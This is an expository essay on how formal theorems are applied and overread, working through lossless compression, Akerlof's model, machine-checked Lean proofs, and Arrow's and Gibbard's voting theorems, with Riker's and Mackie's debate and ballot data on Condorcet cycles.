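# When formal theorems changed research or policy, and when they were overread: from Arrow and Coase to AI alignment

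## What a theorem proves and what it takes to apply one

A theorem is a statement proved from stated assumptions. Mathematicians mostly prove theorems for other mathematicians, but since the mid-twentieth century people have used a few of them in arguments about how to run elections, license radio stations, protect census data and build artificial intelligence. Some of these theorems changed what researchers and governments did, and people often drew conclusions from the same theorems that the proofs do not support. Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem on voting started a field of research, and critics of democracy also used it to argue that elections cannot express a popular will.

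A theorem has the form "if A, then B". The proof shows that B follows from A, but not whether A is true of a particular election, market or computer program. Anyone who applies the theorem to a real case therefore also has to claim that the case meets the assumptions closely enough for the conclusion to hold. This application claim has to be supported by observation and knowledge of the case, and it can be false even when the proof is correct.

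Most of the properties that programmers prove about software have the form "assuming Y is true, X is also true", according to Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025), a newsletter article. For example, binary search, which finds an entry in a list by repeatedly halving the part still to search, provably works if the list is in order, but it can miss an entry if the list is jumbled. A proof of "if A, then B" also implies nothing about cases where A is only nearly true, so B may nearly hold in those cases or fail altogether.

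### No compressor can shorten every file

A lossless compressor turns a file into another, normally shorter, file from which a second program can recover the original exactly. ZIP archives work this way. Every computer file is a string of bits (zeros and ones), so the limits of compression follow from counting strings.

Exact recovery requires that no two files have the same compressed version, because the decompressor could return only one of them. There are 2^n strings of length n but only 2^n − 1 shorter strings (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−1), where the initial 1 counts the empty string). With n = 3, there are eight files and seven shorter strings. A compressor that shortened every file of length n would therefore give at least two of them the same compressed version. Hence a compressor that allows exact recovery must fail to shorten at least one file of each length. This is an impossibility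 theorem, a proof that no procedure can have all of a listed set of properties at once. The properties here are exact recovery and a shorter output for every input.

The same counting gives a stronger result. To save at least k bits on an n-bit file, a compressor must produce an output of n − k bits or fewer, and only 2^(n−k+1) − 1 such strings exist. The share of n-bit files it can shorten this much is therefore below 2^(1−k). It can save a byte (8 bits) or more on fewer than one file in 128. Among files of 1,000 bits, it can shrink fewer than one in 2^949 by 95%.

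Yet file compression works, because the files people keep are not a random draw from all strings. Take a black-and-white scan of 1,000 pixels, one bit per pixel, with at most 50 black pixels. Fewer than 2^287 such images exist. A program can number them and store each image as its 287-bit number, plus one bit to signal that it has done so, which saves about 71% of the space. These images make up less than one in 2^713 of all 1,000-bit strings. The theorem still holds for this program, but the strings it fails to compress look like television static, which people rarely scan. Text compresses for a similar reason, since some letters and words are far more common than others.

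### Four ways of overreading it

Overreading a theorem means drawing a conclusion that its assumptions or its quantifiers ("all", "some" or "most") do not support. Data compression is a useful example because the overread conclusions are well known to be wrong.

The most basic mistake is to read "not all" as "none", as when "no compressor shortens every file" is taken to mean "no compressor shortens any file". Few people would make this mistake about ZIP archives, but it is much easier to make about a voting rule or a learning algorithm, where readers have no everyday experience to check the claim against.

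A subtler error is to treat the worst case as typical. The basic theorem is a worst-case result. It proves that every compressor fails to shorten at least one file of each length, but it doesn't show how common such files are. Someone choosing a compressor for office documents needs to test it on office documents.

The stronger count does not close this gap. It shows that most possible files barely compress, which does not imply that a particular file probably will barely compress. That inference is a counting argument, and it requires the premise that the file arrived as if by a random draw in which every string was equally likely. The premise is about right for the output of a good encryption program, but it is wrong by more than two hundred orders of magnitude for the scan above. Whether it holds depends on where the file came from, and the count does not include that information. The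 same missing premise is at issue in the "no free lunch" theorems, which average a learning method's performance over all possible problems, and in arguments that an advanced AI would probably have dangerous goals because most possible goals are dangerous.

Finally, people take a proof that an ideal is impossible as proof that nothing acceptable is possible. Suppose a compressor uses the first bit of its output as a flag. If its usual method makes the file shorter, it writes 0 and then the compressed version. Otherwise, it writes 1 and then the original file. This program can save most of the space on ordinary files, and it never lengthens any file by more than one bit. Other impossibility theorems may force us to settle for something much further from the ideal, but proving that the ideal is impossible does not by itself show how close we can get.

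The theorem is still useful. Companies sometimes claim to have a compressor that always works, and Might points out in *Impossibly good compression* that one could run such a program on its own output repeatedly until almost nothing was left. CS Field Guide's *Shannon's experiment*, a teaching page, links claims of this sort to multi-million dollar frauds. The theorem is easy to apply to a promise to shrink every file, because computer files are strings of bits and the promise covers all of them. The theorem applies widely because it assumes very little, but for the same reason it gives almost no information about any particular file.

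### Idealised models and the world

Theorems with more interesting conclusions usually need more assumptions, many of them false of any real case. George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market is an example. It assumes that sellers know the quality of their own cars, while buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. It also assumes that the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly upwards from zero, and that each car is worth 1.5 times as much to a buyer as to its owner. At a price p, only owners who value their cars at p or less will sell, so the average car on sale is worth p/2 to its owner and 3p/4 to a buyer. Buyers therefore won't pay p, whatever the price is, and no cars are sold even though every car is worth more to buyers than to its owner.

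In *Credible Worlds*, the economist Sugden (2000) asks what Akerlof's model of the used-car market can tell us about real markets. One could protect the result by writing every assumption into it (if there are two types of trader, if quality has one dimension, and so on), but then, in Sugden's words, it is "not an empirical claim at all: it is a theorem". Akerlof wants readers to believe something broader, roughly that there will be less trade the more sellers know that buyers don't, and this can't be deduced from the model. Sugden thinks the step is inductive. Economists can vary the assumptions and see whether the result survives, which helps, but this only shows whether it holds in other models. To draw conclusions about the real world, they have to see the model as a place that could exist, and reason from it much as one reasons from housing in Baltimore and Detroit to housing in Cleveland.

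This seems right as a description of how good models persuade people, but it is a rather loose test. Sugden admits to having only a few criteria for what makes a model credible, and a plausible model can still be wrong about the market we apply it to.

The philosopher Cartwright (2007), in *Are RCTs the Gold Standard?*, sets a stricter standard. Cartwright separates methods that "clinch" a conclusion from methods that merely "vouch" for it. Deduction from theory and ideal randomised trials both clinch their conclusions, but they apply narrowly, because a conclusion worth having usually rests on demanding assumptions that few real cases satisfy. A trial establishes its result only for the people enrolled in it, and extending that result to anyone else takes further assumptions with much weaker support. Cartwright also warns that if nine premises are almost certain and the tenth is doubtful,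 the argument does not make its conclusion 90% secure, though the conclusion might be true for some other reason. Ten independent premises that are each 90% likely have only about a 35% chance of all being true.

Some false assumptions are harmless. In *The vanity of rigour in economics* (2007), Cartwright compares some of them to the polished plane down which Galileo rolled balls. Removing friction let Galileo see what gravity does by itself, and gravity acts the same way on rough planes. Other assumptions are in a model only because no conclusion would follow without them. In *If no capacities then no credible worlds. But can models reveal capacities?*, a reply to Sugden, Cartwright argues that economics has few basic principles, so its models rely heavily on assumptions about structure, which make their conclusions hard to apply outside the model. Cartwright's approach helps somebody applying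 a theorem to a real case decide what to check first, namely the assumptions the proof depends on most.

### What a machine-checked proof secures

Computers can now check very long proofs step by step, which removes most of the doubt about whether a conclusion follows. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing and checking proofs. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They certified the statement and the proof separately. Experts had already vetted the formal wording of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. The proof still rests on assumptions,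 though very ordinary ones. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

The wording of a formal theorem needs to be checked separately from its proof, because a computer will accept a statement that is worded wrongly. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, contains a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false, because Lean counts zero among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The post also examines 290 theorems that OpenAI had released with Lean code. In around 38 cases, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

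More can go wrong when a theorem is about something outside mathematics, as another example from compression shows. In 2026 AI agents rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved it correct. The central theorem, shown in slides from Lean (2026), is that compressing and then decompressing any data within a size limit gives back the original. A program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, so the proof is no evidence that the new library saves any space.

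A programmer then set an AI agent to attack the code, as described in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me. More than 105 million test runs found no memory errors in the verified code, but they did find two bugs outside it. One was in the software that runs all Lean programs, which the proof assumes is correct. The other was in the part that reads archive files, which nobody had proved anything about. Better proofs can cover more of the system, but some assumptions will always remain. *Igloo* (2020), a paper on verifying networked systems, notes that assumptions such as the model of what an attacker can do "cannot be eliminated through formal proofs".

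### Some terms from AI

Theorems about AI usually concern an agent in a Markov decision process, a model of choice with a set of states, the actions available in each, the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another, and rewards. A reward function assigns a number to states or outcomes, and researchers use it to train an agent or to describe one. The agent policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions; "policy" alone keeps its ordinary meaning, the policy of a government or organisation. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. Nobody knows how to write down a reward function for being a helpful chatbot, so developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's outputs and training moves the model towards the outputs they prefer. Applying a theorem about the best agent policy in a Markov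 decision process to a chatbot therefore requires application claims, often difficult ones, about what the chatbot's states and rewards are and how close training has brought it to the best agent policy.

### Evidence that a theorem changed something

Whether a theorem changed what people did is a separate question from whether they read it correctly. Citation is the weakest evidence of such a change, because authors cite famous theorems for decoration or to support a view they already held.

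The design of a method is better evidence, provided that the designers' reasons are on record. DEFLATE, the compression format behind zlib and most ZIP archives, lets a program store a stretch of data uncompressed, much like the flag described above. Someone who knew the counting theorem would build this, but so would an engineer who had never heard of it and had watched a few files grow. Practice often comes before theory, as it did with gambling, which people did for thousands of years before anyone had a theory of probability.

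The best evidence that a theorem had an effect is a decision that would have gone differently without it. In Edge's *The Power Of One, Two, Three*, a former New Scientist correspondent recalls a publicist's e-mail from the late 1990s about software that would shrink every digital file by at least 95% without losing a single bit. The correspondent turned the story down because, by the pigeonhole principle, no such program could exist. This is one person's recollection, and a sceptical journalist might well have rejected the claim without any mathematics. But the correspondent gives the theorem as the reason, and it does rule out the product as the publicist described it.

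## Arrow's theorem of 1951 and the research it started

Suppose three people rank three options, A, B and C. From best to worst, their rankings are ABC, BCA and CAB. If they vote on the options two at a time, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern in 1785, and economists now call it a Condorcet cycle. The group has no Condorcet winner, meaning an option that beats every other option in head-to-head majority votes. If the group votes on one pair and then puts the winner against the remaining option, the option that sat out the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the order of voting can choose the result.

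Kenneth Arrow came across the cycle more or less by accident. In Kelly's *An Interview with Kenneth J. Arrow* (1987), he recalls asking, as a graduate student, how shareholders with different expectations would choose between investments by majority vote. He found that the firm's preferences could form a cycle, which he assumed was well known and regarded as a nuisance. In the summer of 1948 he went to the RAND Corporation, where researchers were applying game theory to US-Soviet relations. The philosopher Olaf Helmer asked him what it meant to give a country a utility function, since a country is not an individual. Arrow replied that economists had already dealt with this, and Helmer suggested that he write it up. Arrow tried majority voting, which he knew would fail, then other rules, and within weeks had proved that no rule would work.

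### What Arrow proved

Arrow's theorem is about rules that turn individual rankings into a ranking for the group. Each person's ranking may contain ties, but it has to compare every pair of options and be transitive (anyone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z). In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives, the theorem is that with three or more options and a finite number of people, no rule satisfies all of these conditions:

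- Unrestricted domain: the rule produces a result for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking, perhaps with ties, and so never a cycle.
- Pareto: if everybody strictly prefers x to y, the group ranking puts x above y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of x against y depends on people's preferences between x and y, and not on their preferences about any other option.
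- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows, whatever everybody else prefers.

Some rules break only one of these conditions. Pairwise majority voting satisfies everything except social ordering, and copying one person's ranking satisfies everything except non-dictatorship. Condorcet and his successors had mostly compared particular voting methods, but Arrow wrote down the requirements first and asked which methods met them. He could not have reached the theorem by checking rules one at a time, because there are too many even with three people and three options. Three people can rank three options in 2,197 combinations, ties included, and a rule can assign any of 13 rankings to each combination, which gives 13^2197 possible rules.

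The proof in the 1951 book contained a mistake. Arrow had used a weaker domain condition, and had thought it obvious that if nobody is a dictator over all the options, nobody is a dictator over a smaller set of them. The economist Julian Blau showed in 1957 that this does not follow. Requiring the rule to accept every combination of rankings repairs the proof. Arrow told Kelly that this repair was clear at once, and that it was interesting how easily one can go wrong in an argument that seems airtight. The list above uses the corrected conditions.

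### How the proof works

A set of people is decisive if, for every pair of options x and y, the group ranking puts x above y whenever everyone in the set strictly prefers x to y, whatever anyone else prefers. By the Pareto condition, the set of all people is decisive. The proof shows that any decisive set of two or more people contains a smaller decisive set.

The proof first shows that a group able to get its way on one pair of options, against everybody else, can get its way on every pair. Suppose a set of people, G, gets its way on x over y even when everybody else prefers y to x. Take any other option z. Let the members of G rank x above y above z, and let everybody else put y at the top and rank x and z however they like. The group ranking puts x above y, because G gets its way, and y above z, because everybody prefers y to z. By transitivity it puts x above z. By independence, the group's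 ranking of x and z depends only on how each person ranks those two, and the people outside G could have ranked them either way. So G always gets its way on x over z, and similar steps extend this to every other pair.

Suppose a decisive set is split into two parts, L and M. Everybody in L ranks the options A, B, C, everybody in M ranks them B, C, A, and everybody else ranks them C, A, B. This is Condorcet's cycle with groups in place of single voters. L and M both prefer B to C, so the group ranking puts B above C. If it also puts A above C, L has prevailed against everybody else, because only L prefers A to C. Otherwise B, which is above C, must also be above A, and M has prevailed, because only M prefers B to A. In either case, one part has prevailed against everybody else on one pair. A set that can do this on one pair can do it on every pair, so that part is decisive by itself.

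The same step applies to the smaller set, and repeating it eventually leaves one person, who is a dictator. The argument needs a finite number of people, since otherwise the shrinking might never end. Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann later showed that Arrow's conditions can all hold at once with infinitely many voters, though Arrow doubted that this had much to do with the original problem.

### A Borda count that breaks independence

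Independence is the hardest of the conditions to judge, and the Borda count is a sensible rule that violates it. With four candidates, each voter gives four points to their favourite, three to the next, then two, then one. Suppose one voter ranks the candidates A, B, C, D and two voters rank them B, A, C, D. Then A gets 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 points and B gets 3 + 4 + 4 = 11, so B wins. Now suppose the first voter moves B to the bottom, giving A, C, D, B. This lowers B to 9 points and leaves A at 10, so A wins. The group ranking of A and B has reversed even though no voter has changed their mind about which of the two is better.

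Whether this is a defect seems to depend on why the voter moved B. If the voter has learned something terrible about B, the new result is reasonable, because where they rank C and D is evidence of how much worse than A they think B is. If the voter still thinks B is second best and only wants A to win, the voter has benefited from lying. Borda is supposed to have answered this objection by saying that his scheme was meant for honest people.

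Arrow defended the independence condition with the example of a candidate who dies after the votes are in, arguing that the choice among the survivors should not depend on what voters thought of the dead candidate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the example doesn't quite fit, because it changes the list of candidates while preferences stay the same, whereas the condition compares different preferences over the same list. The condition also excludes preferences about candidates who are alive and on the ballot, and who are irrelevant only in the technical sense. In the 1986 conversation that Kelly published, Arrow said that using only information about the two options being compared had seemed very natural, and that he "might have been more disturbed" if its importance had been clear at the time. The open problem he most wanted solved was finding a weaker version of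 the condition, which he hoped would allow a good rule to exist.

### Restricting what people prefer

The early reaction to the theorem was gloomy, especially in welfare economics, the study of what makes a society better or worse off. William Baumol wrote in 1965 that statements about the field's significance had begun to resemble obituary notices. Amartya Sen thought this was a misreading. *The Possibility of Social Choice* (Sen 1999) explains that deriving a single best rule from a list of requirements means adding requirements until only one rule is left, at which point one more would leave none. Results that pick out a good rule therefore tend to be only a requirement away from impossibility theorems, and what matters is whether the requirements are reasonable for the problem at hand.

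Unrestricted domain is the obvious condition to question. Duncan Black studied single-peaked preferences, where the options lie along a line, such as left to right or cheap to expensive, and each person has a favourite and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. With such preferences and an odd number of voters, pairwise majority voting always gives a transitive ranking. The top option is the favourite of the median voter, the one with as many favourites on one side as on the other. It beats any option to its left because the median voter and everyone whose favourite is further right prefer it, and together they form a majority. The same reasoning applies to options on its right.

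Black published this idea in 1948, and Arrow had found it independently a few weeks earlier. Both preceded Arrow's theorem, which gave people a reason to look for more restrictions of this kind. By 1969 Sen and Prasanta Pattanaik had identified the necessary and sufficient conditions for majority voting to be consistent. These are weaker than single-peakedness, but Sen thinks many real situations would still violate them.

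Dividing a cake is one such situation. Suppose three selfish people vote on how to share it. An equal split loses to a half each for the first two people. That division loses to three quarters for the second person and a quarter for the third, which loses to the equal split because the first and third people both prefer it. Majority voting cycles here even though we know that each person wants more cake for themselves, so only some restrictions on the domain prevent cycles.

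Another approach is to relax the requirement that the group's ranking be transitive. Sen showed in 1969 that Arrow's other conditions can hold together if only strict preference has to be transitive, so that the group may be indifferent between x and y and between y and z while preferring x to z. Allan Gibbard then proved that every such rule gives power to an oligarchy, a set of people who determine the group's strict preference when they all agree and who can each veto a strict preference opposite to their own. If everybody is an oligarch, the rule avoids dictatorship but is not very useful, because the vetoes leave the group indifferent about almost anything controversial.

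### Adding information about people's lives

Sen's best-known way out was to give the rule more information than people's rankings. Suppose a law would take money from Peter and give it to Paul. Paul favours it and Peter opposes it. Their rankings alone don't distinguish the case in which Peter is rich and Paul is destitute from the reverse. Independence by itself would allow a rule to treat these cases differently. But Arrow's proof shows that his conditions together do not, because under them whoever prevails on one pair of options prevails on every pair.

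In 1970 Sen replaced each person's ranking with a utility function, which assigns a number to every option, and specified which comparisons between those numbers were meaningful. Arrow's impossibility still holds if we can measure how strongly each person feels but can't compare one person with another. Even rough comparisons between people are enough to remove it. If we can say who is worse off than whom, without saying by how much, we can rank societies by how well off their worst-off member is. This ranking is complete and transitive, respects unanimous preferences, and compares any two societies using only facts about those two. It also doesn't let any one person always get their way.

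Comparisons between people need not cover every case. Sen observes that we can be confident Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than the other Romans lost, even if we can't put everyone's utilities on one exact scale. The comparisons also need not be about happiness, and Sen came to prefer comparing what people are able to do and be. According to the Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech*, Sen opened a new field by showing how the possibility of consistent social preferences depends on such comparisons. Sen's own account is good evidence that the theorem mattered here, because Sen traces later work on measuring poverty and inequality to this wider use of information.

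The same escape is harder to use in elections. Voters can score candidates from 0 to 9, for example, but adding up the scores assumes that one voter's 7 means the same as another's. Arrow did not accept this. "We felt there was no meaning to compare values between people", he told McKenna (2008) in the New Scientist article *Vote of no confidence*. That seems too strong as a general claim, since we readily judge that a starving person is worse off than a rich one. It is more persuasive about ballots, because a voter who slightly prefers one candidate has an incentive to exaggerate.

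### Strategic voting and mechanism design

Arrow had deliberately left such incentives out of his theorem. In the 1970s Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about them. It covers rules that always choose a single winner, without using chance, and that allow voters to have any preferences. If at least three candidates can win under such a rule, either one voter dictates the result or, in some situation, a voter can get a better outcome by misreporting their preferences. The voter who moved B to the bottom in the Borda count was in such a situation.

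Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, derived this from a more general result about game forms, which are the rules of a game without the players' preferences over its outcomes. Except in trivial cases, no game form guarantees every player a dominant strategy, a choice that is at least as good as any other whatever the other players do. The result also covers procedures that don't use rankings, such as ballots on which voters grade candidates (Electowiki, *Gibbard's theorem*), so scoring avoids Arrow's theorem but not Gibbard's. Arrow called Gibbard's work "a bombshell" and was surprised that manipulation raised essentially the same issues as the original theorem.

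Letting chance affect the result does not help much. Drawing one ballot at random and electing its first choice gives nobody a reason to lie, but a candidate with 1% support wins 1% of the time. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, proved that every strategy-proof scheme is a lottery over schemes in which either only one voter affects the result or only two candidates can win.

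These theorems became part of mechanism design, which studies how to write rules so that people pursuing their own interests bring about the result the designer wants. The field was already under way. Leonid Hurwicz had begun formal work on it by 1960, and in 1961 William Vickrey analysed an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidding what the item is worth to you is a dominant strategy in this auction, because your bid affects whether you win but not the price you pay. This doesn't contradict Gibbard's theorem, since the auction assumes that bidders care only about what they themselves get and pay.

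Designers did learn from the theorems that they would need either some assumption like this or a weaker goal than making honesty always the best choice. Single-peaked preferences are another such assumption. Suppose a committee sets a budget by taking the median of its members' proposals. A member who wants less than the median can change the result only by proposing more than the median, which pushes the budget further from what they want. In 1980 Hervé Moulin extended this to a whole class of rules that give voters no reason to misreport, by adding "phantom" voters, which are fixed ballots counted alongside the real ones.

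### Putting criteria in place of voters

Researchers have also applied Arrow's framework to problems without voters. An engineer comparing designs by cost, weight and safety has several rankings to combine, and so does a scientist comparing theories by simplicity and fit to the data. Samir Okasha argued in 2011 that Arrow's theorem threatens the idea that scientists choose rationally between theories. His argument requires each of Arrow's conditions to apply to theory choice. Unrestricted domain, the condition that a rule must work for every combination of rankings, is especially doubtful. Voters could have had other preferences, but a criterion can rank a given set of options in only one way, as Susan Hurley pointed out about moral values. There may then be no reason to want a rule that meets this condition.

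### How often rules fail

Arrow's theorem is a worst-case result. It implies that any voting rule meeting all but one of his conditions will violate the remaining one for some combination of voters' preferences, but it doesn't show how often such combinations occur.

How often majority voting produces a Condorcet cycle depends on how voters' preferences are distributed. With three voters, three options and no ties, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings (about 5.6%) produce a cycle. With a very large number of voters the figure is about 8.8%, and it rises as options are added. These figures are the chances of a cycle only if each voter's ranking is an independent random draw in which every ranking is equally likely. If preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, the chance is zero. In the three-voter case, this is because a cycle needs each option to be some voter's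 last choice, and no voter with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle option last. By contrast, when selfish people divide a cake, some majority can always improve on any proposed division.

Arrow said much the same in later life. After remarking that most systems would not work badly all of the time, he told McKenna for the New Scientist of 12 April 2008, "All I proved is that all can work badly at times". The article is unreliable on the theorem itself. Smith (2008), in *Another messed-up New Scientist piece on voting*, describes it as full of errors, and it wrongly includes equal treatment of all candidates among Arrow's conditions. But the quoted remark is accurate if "all" means all rules based on rankings and "work badly" means breaking one of the five conditions. Arrow's claim is much more modest than that of the political scientist William Riker, who used the theorem in 1982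 to argue that there is no coherent popular will for elections to express.

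## Arrow's theorem as an argument about democracy and voting reform, 1982 to 2026

William Riker, a political scientist at the University of Rochester, did more than anyone else to turn Arrow's theorem into an argument about democracy. His book *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) attacks what he called populism, the view that policy ought to be what the people want and that people are free when their wishes are law. This view assumes that the people as a body want something, and that voting can reveal what it is. Riker thought social choice theory, the field that grew out of Arrow's theorem, had refuted this assumption.

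### Riker's argument

Different voting methods can pick different winners from the same preferences, and every method based on rankings breaks at least one of Arrow's conditions. Riker inferred that no method has a special claim to show what the people want, so populists can't appeal to a correct one. He therefore called election results "arbitrary". Dowding (2006), in *Can Populism Be Defended?*, explains that Riker meant the results need not reflect the true structure of voters' preferences, not that they were random.

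Riker then considered a populist who accepts all this but still picks a reasonable voting method and defines the popular will as whatever it selects. Riker replied that outcomes can be manipulated, either by strategic voters, as in Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem, or by whoever controls the agenda. We can't see which votes were sincere, so he concluded that even unmanipulated outcomes are meaningless because "they cannot be distinguished from manipulated ones" (quoted in Bet On It's *Riker and the Mathematician's Fallacy*).

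Riker still favoured elections, but he wrote that "the function of voting is to control officials, and no more" (quoted in Kurrild-Klitgaard, *Empirical social choice*, 2014). Officials who might lose their jobs have a reason not to be corrupt or oppressive, even if nobody can say which policies the voters want. Riker relied mainly on constitutional limits for protection against governments that claim to speak for the people. He also hoped that knowledge of social choice theory would spread, though he called this "a task for generations" (quoted in Cafe Hayek, *Quotation of the Day*, 2013).

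### The chaos theorem

Arrow's theorem implies only that voting can go wrong. To argue that it usually does, Riker drew on the chaos theorem, which Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 and Norman Schofield extended in 1978. The theorem applies to policies that differ in two or more respects.

Suppose three legislators, A, B and C, are setting a budget for schools and roads. A wants to spend 10 million on each, B wants 20 million on schools and 10 million on roads, and C wants 10 million on schools and 20 million on roads. Each prefers the budget closer to their ideal on a graph with schools on one axis and roads on the other. The current budget is 12 million on each. B and C vote to replace it with 17 million on each. A and B then vote to replace that with 17 million on schools and 4 million on roads, and A and C vote to replace that with 4 million on each. After three majority votes, the legislators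 have a budget that all three like less than the one they started with.

McKelvey proved that this is the normal case. With preferences of this kind, a Condorcet winner exists only if the voters' ideal points balance in a very special way. If none exists, some sequence of majority votes leads from any policy to any other.

The theorem shows that such a path exists, but not that legislatures follow it. To lead the three legislators to 4 and 4, a chair would need to know their preferences, be free to propose anything, and face legislators who never look ahead. If B foresaw the last vote, B would do better to reject the first proposal, and the budget would stay where it was.

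Some political scientists nevertheless took the theorem to mean that "anything can happen" in politics. Fiorina and Shepsle (1980), in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, complained that the chaos results had already caused "much mischief", and argued that a science of politics could do without the kind of equilibrium that the theorems rule out. The more productive response was to ask why real legislatures are fairly stable, and here the theorem clearly changed what researchers study. Shepsle, a former student of Riker's, had argued in 1979 that legislatures' rules are part of the answer, for example because they limit which amendments members may propose. Riker (1982), in *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions*, similarly recommended looking for regularities in institutions.

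### Mackie's re-examination of the history

The political scientist Gerry Mackie had spent years organising forestry workers before graduate school, and the models he was taught there bore no relation to the politics he had seen. In *A long, dark shadow over democratic politics*, he recalls asking someone who knew China well about the student movement for democracy there. The person replied that Arrow and Riker had shown democracy to be arbitrary and meaningless, and that China needed paternalistic dictatorship by the Communist Party. This is a bad overreading even if Riker was right about everything, because dictatorship also violates one of Arrow's conditions.

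Mackie's book *Democracy Defended* (2003) is mostly about whether cycles and manipulation happen. Riker had used detailed historical cases to support his claim that they are common, and Mackie re-examined those cases. One was the Wilmot Proviso of 1846, an amendment to prohibit slavery in lands the United States was about to acquire from Mexico. Riker claimed that members of the House of Representatives had cyclical preferences among three options: the money for the acquisition, the money with the amendment, and neither. Mackie (2003) argues in *Unmanipulating the manipulation* that Riker misread the vote in the Congressional record and that a corrected reading shows no cycle.

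The presidential election of 1860 is harder to settle because voters weren't asked to rank the candidates. According to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *1860 and electoral systems* (2008), Riker estimated their rankings and found a cycle in which Abraham Lincoln, Stephen Douglas or John Bell could each have won under different rules. In *Antebellum politics concluded* (2003), Mackie reports that pairwise comparison, the Borda count and three other rules all choose Douglas. Lincoln won a majority in the Electoral College with about 40% of the popular vote. On Mackie's figures, voters did have a collective preference, and the rule in use failed to reflect it.

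In *Is Democracy Impossible?*, Mackie argues that the case generalises and that Riker's examples show only what is logically possible. Real people's rankings are at least mildly correlated, and when they are, reasonable voting rules tend to agree.

### Replies to Mackie

Dowding thinks the historical chapters are the best part of Mackie's book but finds it less convincing on why Riker was wrong in theory. He also points out that Mackie sets aside a good example of agenda manipulation, in which Charles Plott and Michael Levine steered a flying club's decision about which plane to buy.

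Dowding's theoretical point is that when voting methods disagree, none is obviously the right one. He adapts an example from Mackie in which five business school staff and four teetotal theologians choose one drink for a reception. The business school ranks beer first and coffee second, and the theologians rank coffee first and beer last. With six drinks on the list, the Borda count picks coffee over beer, 40 points to 25. The organiser, who wants alcohol, then adds wine, gin, whisky and vodka. The business school prefers all four to coffee, while the theologians rank them below beer. Beer now wins, 61 to 56. If the theologians notice and dishonestly move beer to the bottom, coffee wins again, 56 to 45.

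Most people will sympathise with the theologians here. Dowding argues that this is because we think people who won't drink alcohol deserve special protection, which a liberal would provide through rights, and not because we think the Borda count measures the general will. That seems right, and it supports a limited version of Riker's claim, that we can't use a theorem to determine which method reflects what the people want when reasonable methods disagree. But Arrow's theorem gives us little reason to doubt a result on which reasonable methods agree.

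Ingham (2013), in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, disputes the last step of Riker's argument, which goes from the claim that the popular will is meaningless to the minimal defence of elections. Under one hypothetical rule, an incumbent loses office only if a challenger wins a majority and a hundred dice all come up six. Voters can still remove officials under this rule, so it meets Riker's definition of democracy. Riker can't object that officials would have no reason to do what voters want if "what voters want" is meaningless. In a citizens' assembly, people control policy by voting on it directly, whether or not they have a collective will. Ingham concludes that Riker's premises favour the direct democracy he opposed.

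Dowding defends Riker by arguing that elections need only make bad politicians somewhat more likely to lose than good ones. This may be enough to justify elections, but it requires results to carry some information about what voters think, which is hard to reconcile with calling the results meaningless.

### Cycles in real ballots

Ranked ballots allow a more direct test than historical reconstruction. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) looked for Condorcet winners in nearly 2,000 elections and more than 22,000 polls from a free online voting service.

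| Source of ballots | Contests | With a Condorcet winner | Average options | Average voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 536 (99.6%) | 5 | 70,794 |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 1,056 (98.7%) | 7 | 5,125 |
| Australia | 328 | 328 (100%) | 6 | 48,475 |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 16,425 (73.62%) | 9* | 33* |

*Averages for the polls that have a Condorcet winner.

If voters picked their rankings at random, about a quarter of large elections with five candidates would have no Condorcet winner. The American figure is two in 538, or 0.4%. One was a 2021 city council race in Minneapolis, where Robin Wonsley Worlobah beat Yusra Arab by 15 votes, Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225, and Gordon beat Worlobah by 73. The other was a 2022 school board race in Oakland. (The American set also includes 28 elections for officers of the American Psychological Association, so not all of it is politics.)

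The online polls have only a few dozen voters, so two options can easily tie, and a tie at the top leaves a poll with no Condorcet winner even if there is no cycle. The 26% of polls without a Condorcet winner is therefore not an estimate of how often cycles occur. The polls also have more options, which gives cycles more chances to arise. In elections, parties and campaigns probably make cycles less likely by encouraging voters to place candidates on a left-right line, whereas an online poll can be about anything.

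Other evidence falls between these figures. Kurrild-Klitgaard describes a survey by Adrian Van Deemen that found cycles in 9% to 10% of 265 collective choices, and a study of how Danish parties chose mayors in 2009 that found probable cycles in four of 97 cases. The survey may overstate the general rate if researchers tend to examine cases where they already suspect a cycle. Even so, its rate is far below what Riker's claim that cycles are almost everywhere would imply.

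None of this tests the chaos theorem very well. Ingham points out that a legislature dividing a budget has effectively infinite options, and nobody can ask its members to rank them all. Mackie cites laboratory committees that reached stable decisions as evidence against the theorem, but the experimenters had given those committees preferences with no Condorcet winner, so the experiments show that groups can settle on a decision even when some majority would prefer another. Riker was therefore wrong about how often cycles occur in elections with a short list of candidates, but he may have been right about budgets and taxes.

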